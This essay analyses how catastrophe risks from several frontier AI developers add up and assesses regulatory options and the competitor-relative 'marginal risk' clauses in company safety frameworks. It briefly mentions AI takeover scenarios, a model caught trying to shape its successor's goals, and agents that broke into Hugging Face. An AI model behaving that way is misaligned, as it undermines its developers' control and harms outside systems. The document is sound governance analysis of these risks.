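∂(total risk)/∂p₁ = (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the chance that none of the other developers causes a catastrophe. Making developer 1 safer helps only in futures where no other developer would have caused one.

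In case B, one developer has a 10 percent risk and five have 3 percent each. Taking one percentage point off the worst developer's risk lowers the total by 0.86 points, while taking one off a careful developer's risk lowers it by 0.80. The worst developer matters more mainly because it has more risk to remove. Equal reductions in hazard lower total risk by the same amount whichever developer makes them, because total risk depends only on the sum of the hazards.

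Making one developer safer helps little when the others are very dangerous. If five other developers each have a 50 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the slope for developer 1 is only about 0.03. The safer the others are, the more an improvement at developer 1 reduces total risk.

### Comparing the policies

The table applies the same policies to all three groups of six developers. In case A, the worst developer has a 10 percent risk and the others have 0.1 percent each. In case C, all six have a 4 percent risk, so "the worst" can be any of them.

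| Policy | Total risk in case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.4% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Halve the worst developer's risk | 5.5% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Halve the risk of each of the other five | 10.2% | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| Bring the worst down to the others' level | 0.6% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| Close the worst developer | 0.5% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| Halve all six risks | 5.2% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

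In case A, halving the risks of the five careful companies would lower the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. In case B, the same policy would lower the total risk more than halving the worst developer's risk would, and slightly more than cutting the worst developer's risk to 3 percent.

If one developer accounts for more than half of the total hazard, halving its hazard reduces the total more than halving everyone else's. The worst developer can therefore be the better target without reaching the 90 percent threshold for dominance. In case B it accounts for 41 percent, so if the regulator can choose only one option, halving the others' hazard reduces the total more.

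Closing the worst developer in case B cuts total risk to 14.1 percent only if its work stops, but its researchers, chips and customers would probably move to competitors. If that raised the risk of each remaining company from 3 to 4 percent, the total would be 18.5 percent, no better than if the regulator had halved the worst developer's risk and left it in business.

### Where the cheapest reductions are

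Halving the risk at five companies may cost more than halving it at one. Suppose each halving costs the same at any company. In case B, the first halving at the worst developer removes 0.054 of hazard and the second 0.026, while a halving at one of the others removes only 0.015.

Halving the worst developer's risk twice brings the total down to 16.3 percent. That is slightly better than halving the risk once at each of the other five, and it takes two halvings instead of five. The developer's risk is then 2.5 percent, which is no longer the highest. A third halving there would remove only 1.3 percentage points, so the regulator should turn to the other companies.

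Each dollar should be spent where it removes the most hazard. If a dollar cuts hazard by the same proportion at every company, it should always be spent on the company with the highest hazard at the time. So it can be right to act on the worst developer first even when it accounts for less than half of the total hazard.

In practice, the cost of reducing risk will differ between companies. A careless developer may have neglected simple precautions that its competitors took years ago, which would make its risk especially cheap to reduce. But reducing it could cost more if the developer is in another country, fights the regulator in court, or has released an open-weight model that it can't recall. In case B, the worst developer remains the best place to start unless halving its risk costs more than about 3.5 times as much as halving another developer's.

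Some measures also need to be developed only once to help every company. A new training method that halved all six risks in case B would lower the total to 11.9 percent, a larger reduction than closing the worst developer would achieve. The cost of developing the method and getting companies to adopt it should then be compared with the cost of enforcement against one company.

### What medicine learned about high-risk groups

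Nobody can count AI catastrophes by company, but other fields have long records of who suffered or caused harm. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 2001), first published in 1985, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways to prevent disease. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or try to lower everyone's risk a little.

Case B follows the same arithmetic as Rose's argument that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 each had a very low risk, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13 percent.

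Dementia is a more recent example. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* cites research on four scores that doctors could use to identify people at high risk. With the threshold set to keep false alarms low, 84 to 91 percent of the people who later developed dementia had been classified as normal risk, and the scores did no better than age alone.

Rose's result depends on the distribution of risk. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that targeting the high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases occur in that group. *Combating Disease Mongering* describes Rose's warning that when everyone is treated, each person has only a small chance of benefiting but is exposed to any side effects. Strict rules for all AI developers could have the same drawback. In case A, five careful companies would bear the burden of new rules and the public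 would gain almost nothing.

### Do past offenders cause most of the future harm?

*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 American physicians from 2005 through 2014. About 1 percent of all physicians accounted for 32 percent of the claims, which looks like a strong case for concentrating on the worst doctors.

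The physicians in that 1 percent had at least two paid claims each. The other 68 percent of claims came from physicians who had only one in the ten years, so those claims would have remained even if hospitals had known in advance which physicians would have multiple claims and had removed them all.

Hospitals can't know this in advance, so it matters how well a doctor's past predicts later claims. In *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (2023), Hyman, Lerner and colleagues sorted 881,876 physicians by their paid claims from 2009 through 2013, then looked at the next five years. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

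| Paid claims in 2009–2013 | Physicians | Chance of a claim in 2014–2018 | Share of all physicians with a later claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% | 83% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% | 13% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% | 2.8% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% | 1.3% |

Physicians with three or more claims against them were 11 times as likely to face a later claim as physicians with none. Yet 63 percent of this group had no claim in the next five years, and the group made up only 1.3 percent of the physicians who had one. Most later claims were against physicians with no earlier claims, because there were so many such physicians.

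The differences between physicians were still real. In a simulation where claims arrived at random, about 16 physicians had three or more in the later period, compared with 883 in the actual data. A bad record is therefore a good reason to look closely at a physician, but removing everyone with one would barely reduce the total.

A bad record may also partly reflect the work someone does. Boodman (2016) reports the objection that some doctors take on riskier patients and procedures. Studdert conceded this but said it didn't explain the whole pattern.

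### Replacing police officers in Chicago

Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, asked what would happen if a police force replaced its "bad apples". They first looked at five years of complaints against 11,283 Chicago officers. The 10 percent of officers with the most use-of-force complaints received 70 percent of them, and the top 2 percent received 26 percent.

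Much of this concentration would have appeared even if all the officers had behaved alike. If a city has 1,000 officers and five serious complaints, at most five officers, or half a percent of the force, account for all of them, even if those officers are no worse than the rest. Chalfin and Kaplan call this data density bias. When they assigned the Chicago complaints to officers at random, the top 2 percent still received 18 percent of the force complaints. The real figure was higher, but not by nearly as much as a comparison with 2 percent would suggest.

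They then simulated a policy that ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by complaints during their first 18 months and replaced the worst 10 percent with officers from the middle of the ranking. Over the following ten years, force complaints fell by only about 6 percent. Replacing the worst 2 percent reduced these complaints by 2 percent.

Early complaints predicted later ones to some extent. Of the officers in the top 2 percent for force complaints during the first 18 months, 18 percent were in the top 2 percent over the next ten years, and nearly half were in the top 20 percent. But the officers who replaced them also received complaints. Officers at the 90th percentile of the early ranking later received 2.76 complaints each, compared with 1.67 for the median officer, so replacing an officer at that level prevented only about one complaint in a decade.

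Replacing the worst officers reduced complaints more when it was based on a longer record. *Removing 'bad apples' from police forces unlikely to significantly reduce use-of-force complaints* (2021), a summary of the published version, reports that replacing the worst 10 percent after five years of observation cut use-of-force complaints by 16 percent. But by then those officers had already been drawing complaints for five years, and dismissing so many would be politically difficult.

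Rare and expensive harms may be more concentrated. In Chicago research summarized by the American Economic Association, the 1 percent of police officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits as other officers. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city more than $6 million from 2009 to 2014. Below roughly the top 10 to 20 percent, officers with allegations differed little from officers with none. A regulator might therefore be able to identify the worst offenders even if it can't rank everyone else.

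Chalfin and Kaplan also stress that their simulation measures only the effect of removing officers. The benefit could be much larger if officers who would never have been flagged behave better because they see that misconduct has consequences. Penalties for the worst AI developer might make its competitors safer in the same way.

### What carries over to AI developers

Rose's argument is weaker for AI than for medicine because there are only a few frontier developers. The most dangerous 1 percent of doctors are outnumbered 99 to 1, so they would have to be 99 times as dangerous per person as the rest to cause half of the harm. Among nine AI companies, the worst would account for half of the total hazard if it were only eight times as hazardous as the average of the others.

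Data density bias is far worse. After the first AI catastrophe, one company would account for all AI catastrophes, even if all the companies had been equally dangerous. Smaller incidents are more common, but still so rare that a ranking based on them would partly measure luck and how open each company is about its incidents.

But a regulator can examine a company's models, safeguards and plans before anything goes wrong, and in far more detail than a police department could examine 11,000 officers. Nobody knows whether such inspections would predict catastrophes better than complaints predict misconduct, because there are no catastrophes to test them against.

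### A limit for each company

A regulator could set the same maximum risk for every company without first deciding which is the worst. Only companies above the limit would have to reduce their risk. In case B, a limit of 3 percent would force only the worst developer to improve, and total risk would fall from 22.7 to 16.7 percent.

That total is still more than five times the limit, and ten companies at the limit would carry 26.3 percent. To keep total risk at R with n companies, the limit for each must be

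p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

For a total risk of 5 percent, the limit would be 0.85 percent per company with six companies and 0.57 percent with nine. The regulator would have to tighten the limit whenever a new company entered the field, or license only a fixed number of companies.

A limit can also backfire if careful companies treat it as permission to take more risk. In case A, a 3 percent limit lowers total risk from 10.4 to 3.5 percent if the five careful companies stay at 0.1 percent. If they all relaxed to 3 percent, the total would rise to 16.7 percent, higher than with no limit.

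One way to avoid both problems would be to cap the industry's total hazard and divide it into allowances that companies could trade. A company that could reduce its hazard cheaply would do so and sell its spare allowances, and a newcomer would have to buy some before it could start. This would work in principle because the hazards of independent developers add, so a unit of hazard contributes the same amount to the total whichever company holds it. But the market would need hazard estimates that buyers, sellers and courts all accept, and nobody knows how to produce them.

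### The proposal for outside risk assessors

In August 2026, AI Futures Project described how a government might enforce a limit on each company's risk. Several independent assessors would have the same access as the company's own employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period, since a single failure would be irreversible and the risk must therefore be judged in advance. The company's official risk would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, and the government would require it to stay below a threshold.

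Such a threshold is attractive because a company can meet it however it likes. It might choose a safer design even if that made its models ten times less efficient, or withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to shape its successor's goals. A company with strong evidence that its models were safe could keep developing them. AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system if governments execute it well, but also the hardest of its four options to introduce.

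In its worked example, the dangerous stage lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. The regime reduces this to around 40 percent, or an average of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. With six companies at that rate, the risk over 18 months would be 66 percent, which would undo most of the benefit.

AI Futures Project acknowledges several weaknesses in the system. The risk estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. The system rewards low risk in the near term and may do little for long-term safety research. Existing outside reviews of AI companies also don't provide the numbers it would need. For example, one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doesn't quantify risk.

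The simpler options restrict every company equally. A government could pause improvements to frontier models, or require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Alternatively, it could let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Inspectors can check these rules more easily than a risk estimate, but the rules slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

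### One restrained company or a common rule?

Li Gan's November 2026 model of companies competing for a commercial prize compares restraint by one company with a rule for all of them. Three identical companies each devote a constant share of their computing power to making AI more capable and 5 percent to safety. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

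The numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Gan takes the 18 months and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share.

In this scenario, a racing company will delay another month only if doing so removes at least 0.083 of hazard. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint value would require the delay to remove only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from competing for the prize, which doesn't benefit the companies as a group because one of them will win it anyway. The rest arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

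Under the best common rule, the companies would cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, take 69 months instead of 18, and carry a total risk of 6 percent. The table shows what happens if only one company accepts a limit.

| Limit on research | Research share of the two unrestrained companies | Total risk with one company restrained | Total risk with all three restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
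| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one company achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit achieves when it applies to every company, mostly because the other companies' risks remain. If one of three equal companies became almost harmless and the other two didn't change, total risk would be about 61 percent. It is 57 percent instead because the rivals slow down too.

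Rivals slow down here, the opposite of what people usually fear when a careful company pauses, but this isn't a general result. Gan finds that a small restraint slows rivals when the prize is large compared with the value each company keeps even if it loses, and speeds them up when the prize is smaller. The scenario's numbers lie exactly on the boundary, where a small restraint has no effect on rivals and only a larger one slows them.

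Adding companies speeds up the race in Gan's main version. With two companies, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into research, and the total risk is 53 percent. With three, the risk is 75 percent. With four or five, it is 81 percent, because they put all their computing power except the safety share into research. These increases come entirely from racing, since an extra company adds no hazard of its own in this version.

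The model also gives a reason for caution about making every company safer without limiting speed. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, total risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace. But the companies would respond by racing harder, so it would fall only to 66 percent. Requiring all three to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety, five times as much as before, would lower total risk to 54 percent. The same requirement combined with a common limit on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

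Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop. In the model, such audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they don't change how much each company gains from speed.

These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the dangerous stage would take less than about 13 months at full speed, the assumed half share for research is not a stable outcome at any strength of competition.

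Because the three companies are identical, the model also can't show how much restraining an unusually dangerous one would reduce risk. Adding the companies' hazards gives a rough estimate. If one company carried 80 percent of the hazard behind the 75 percent figure, making it harmless would cut total risk to 24 percent, even if its competitors changed nothing.

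## May a careful developer relax because a rival is riskier?

Several companies argue in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they plan to manage severe risks, that they could drop some precautions with little added harm if a rival's model can already do the same damage. This can be true for misuse. But where developers' hazards add, a careful company's small share of the total risk doesn't mean that dropping precautions would add only a little to it.

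### What the frameworks allow

Williams and colleagues counted 13 organizations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered marginal risk relative to competitors. This is the risk a developer adds to a world in which its competitors' models already exist.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, has a section called "Marginal risk" for the case in which another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements. The announcement of that version, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists four conditions:

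1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened this exception considerably. If a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

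The other four were less explicit. Google DeepMind might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft compared its models with the tools people already had, including open-weight models. Amazon considered whether a model gave a material advantage over existing research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

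Meta went furthest in principle, saying a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which would be enough for an attack. Removing only one would leave the attack possible, so neither model reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

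### What the newer versions say

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy drops the sentence about a "small" increase but keeps the comparison with competitors. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to bring about regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

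These procedures are better than the old clause, which was in a footnote. GovAI points out, though, that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and might weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but leaving out a precaution has the same effect on hazard as removing it, so the arithmetic applies to both versions of the policy.

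OpenAI has kept its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still links to the April 2025 version.

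### How much does one developer add?

If developers' risks are independent, the risk that developer 1 adds to the total is its own risk times the chance that all the others avoid a catastrophe:

added risk = p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) … (1 − pₙ)

In case B, where the worst of six developers has a 10 percent risk and the other five have 3 percent each, there is about an 80 percent chance that a careful developer's five competitors all avoid a catastrophe. So the careful developer adds 2.4 percentage points to the total risk, four fifths of what it would add if it were the only developer.

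If one careful developer relaxed to the worst developer's 10 percent risk, the total catastrophe risk would rise from 22.7 to 28.3 percent. If all five careful developers did, it would rise to 46.9 percent.

The table varies the risk of the worst developer and leaves the other five at 3 percent. The last column shows what happens if one of the five lowers its safety to the worst developer's level.

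| Worst developer's risk | One careful developer's hazard share | What it adds to total risk | Further increase if it matches the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17% | 2.6 points | none |
| 10% | 12% | 2.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 6% | 1.9 points | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3 points | 7.7 points |

As the worst developer's risk rises from 3 to 30 percent, the careful developer's share of the total risk falls by nearly two thirds, but the amount it adds to the total falls by only a little more than a quarter. Measured as hazard, the amount it adds stays at 0.03 in every row.

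Matching a rival also adds more to total risk the riskier the rival is, up to the point where the rival's own risk is a little over 50 percent, because the careful developer lowers its standards further. A rule that lets a company lower its standards to a competitor's level therefore permits the largest relaxations when the competitor is very dangerous and total risk is already high.

A careful developer's risk is small compared with a reckless one's, and usually small compared with the total. Neither comparison shows whether that risk is acceptable, and having a reckless competitor doesn't reduce it.

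### When the addition really is small

The last row of the table shows one exception. A developer adds little risk when another will very probably cause a catastrophe anyway. But every developer can say this about the rest. In the earlier example of one developer at 90 percent and five at 50 percent, total risk was 99.7 percent, yet the amounts that each developer adds to the total sum to only 4.4 points. All six could therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk while together making catastrophe almost certain.

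Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions still hold every operator liable, and in principle AI companies could face similar claims. A company that recognized a danger and then weakened its safeguards because of a competitor would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

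Shared failures are the second exception. If 2 percentage points of every developer's risk in case B come from one common failure, a careful developer accounts for only 0.9 points of the 14.5 percent total. It still isn't safe for that developer to relax. If its risk rose to 10 percent through new mistakes of its own, the total would rise to 20.7 percent, a slightly larger increase than under full independence. Its present risk adds little because most of it overlaps with other developers' failures, but its new mistakes need not overlap with anything. Relaxing would be harmless only if the new mistakes happened only in futures where the worst developer fails anyway.

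The clauses best fit the third exception, in which attackers choose the weakest model, subject to the conditions about what attackers know, how easily they can switch models and whether they combine them. The clauses fit model theft even better. If a company's model can do nothing that a freely downloadable one can't, a thief gains little by stealing it, and expensive security around it may be wasted. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing companies to compare themselves with open models on security, while it is less clear whether they may do so on other safety measures. Drawing the line between security and other safety measures seems about right to me.

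OpenAI's fourth condition also makes most sense for misuse, because attackers will still prefer the rival as long as OpenAI's safeguards are somewhat better. Being somewhat better than a rival does little to prevent loss of control. A developer in case B that relaxed from 3 to 9 percent would still be safer than the 10 percent rival, but it would raise the total risk to 27.5 percent. The third condition, no meaningful increase in overall risk, should forbid this. If OpenAI applies that condition strictly, its clause will hardly ever cover loss of control.

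### A dispute about the third developer

An online exchange about marginal risk shows how much depends on the rule for combining risks. A critic of the concept argued that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, that fraction is probably unacceptable too.

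A commenter replied with an example of three developers, each 80 percent likely to build a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10 percent chance of aligning it well enough that it won't. They are equally likely to build one first, and the first system determines the outcome because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous successors.

With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds in building such a system is 96 percent, and 90 percent of that gives an 86.4 percent chance of doom. With three, the figures are 99.2 and 89.3 percent. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

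The critic conceded that the estimate was too naive. It ignored cases in which two systems would each have killed everyone, and failures that developers share because they use similar technology. But the critic also noted that more competition might encourage more risk-taking.

The commenter's small figure depends on the winner-only rule, under which only the first developer to reach decisive capability matters. Each developer has a 72 percent chance of building a misaligned superintelligence (90 percent of 80). If any of the three could cause the catastrophe independently, the total risk would be 92.2 percent with two developers and 97.8 percent with three. The third developer would then add 5.6 points, about twice the commenter's figure. Its share of the hazard would be a third, as the critic first supposed, and its addition looks small only because the total is close to 100 percent.

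It also depends on somebody else almost certainly building the system. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of building it instead of 80 percent, the same rule would give a total risk of 17.1 percent with two developers and 24.4 percent with three. The third developer would then account for 30 percent of the total, much as the critic claimed.

The example also concerns whether to enter the race, not how careful to be in it. Suppose the third developer has a 50 percent chance of aligning its system, while the other two still have 10 percent. Total risk is then 76.1 percent, 10 points lower than without the third developer, because that developer sometimes wins. If it relaxed to its rivals' standard, total risk would rise to 89.3 percent. So although adding a third careless developer barely raises total risk in this model, a careful developer that becomes careless raises it by 13.2 points.

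### Can a company tell whether the exception applies?

To use a competitor-relative clause properly, a company must establish that the other model has reached the dangerous capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to establish, and the frameworks they reviewed do not explain how companies would do it.

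Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, it might have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable. The second step may be harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't learn everything that happened before release from how a model behaves. Different methods can also protect equally well, so a company that doesn't recognize a competitor's method may conclude that the competitor has no safeguard.

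A company with several competitors also has several chances to make a mistake in its own favour. Suppose five rivals are all as careful as the company itself, but it has a 20 percent chance of misjudging each one as less careful. If the errors are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one rival will seem to justify relaxing. Commercial pressure would make this worse, because the company wants a reason to relax. GovAI made a similar point about Anthropic's old clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't.

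### The case for keeping up

The companies' best argument holds even if the added risk is not small. Safeguards take money, time and computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A careful developer that adopts safeguards its competitors skip may fall behind and, as Anthropic fears, lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

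This justifies relaxing only if the careful developer's presence at the frontier removes at least as much hazard as its relaxation adds. In case B, going from 3 to 10 percent adds 0.075 of hazard. The other five developers have a combined hazard of 0.227, so the relaxed developer's keeping up would have to make their hazard a third lower than if it had stayed strict and fallen behind. Going from 3 to 4 percent would require a reduction of less than 5 percent, which is at least conceivable if the developer's safety research is good and competitors adopt it.

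Here a riskier rival does help the case. If the worst developer had a 30 percent risk instead of 10, a 16 percent fall in the others' hazard would offset the larger relaxation, since there would be more hazard to remove. But the company must also show that it can influence the rival, and reckless companies may be the hardest to influence.

A company making this argument should present it as a claim about benefits, with evidence that its research or example has changed what others do. Anthropic's current policy asks for a separate analysis of benefits. The calculation also leaves out a third option, in which the company keeps strict safety standards, loses some ground to its rivals and stays close enough to influence them. OpenAI seems to have chosen something like this recently. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra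 to meet the company's safety standards, and acknowledges that these requirements slow releases.

Companies would not have to choose between care and influence if their competitors faced the same requirements. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, OpenAI has called on leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage.

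### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues warn that competitor-relative clauses could lower standards suddenly. If several companies measure themselves against the least responsible one, a single defector allows all of them to relax at once, and each has a commercial reason to do so. Suppose the five careful developers in case B relax to 10 percent risk one after another. Total risk rises from 22.7 to 28.3 percent, then to 33.5, 38.3, 42.7 and 46.9. The first company adds 5.6 points and the last only 4.1, although both raise their own risk by the same amount, so each company has a better excuse to relax than the one before it.

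OpenAI's promise to stay above the other developer would limit such a fall but not prevent it. Five companies at 9 percent risk and one at 10 percent would still produce a total risk of about 44 percent.

Standards could also slip gradually, without any company defecting. If each of the six companies raised its risk by about half a percentage point every three months, after two years the careful companies would be at almost 7 percent each and the total at about 39 percent. Williams and colleagues think this is plausible unless a regulator or some other body watches the total, because each company sees only its own small increases.

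Even a company that measures carefully can miss the change because of the baseline it chooses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose each new model makes a biological attack 20 percent more likely to succeed than the best model before it. Every release then shows a 20 percent increase against a post-AI baseline, even though by the tenth model the chance has grown more than sixfold from the pre-AI baseline.

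A post-AI baseline is useful for judging what one more release would change. But a company can't use it to judge whether the risk has become too high, because the baseline rises with every release, including the company's own. The paper recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

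Other industries rarely let a company lower its safety standards because a competitor is more dangerous. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they find is in biosecurity, where the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus may count as fairly low if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulation that frontier AI companies do not have.

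Many companies modelled their frameworks on the earlier version of Anthropic's policy. GovAI fears that they may now cite the rewritten version as a reason to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the risk reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced with it. A company with a good record may have more influence of this kind than a reckless one, because competitors can weaken their commitments as it did and still call themselves responsible.
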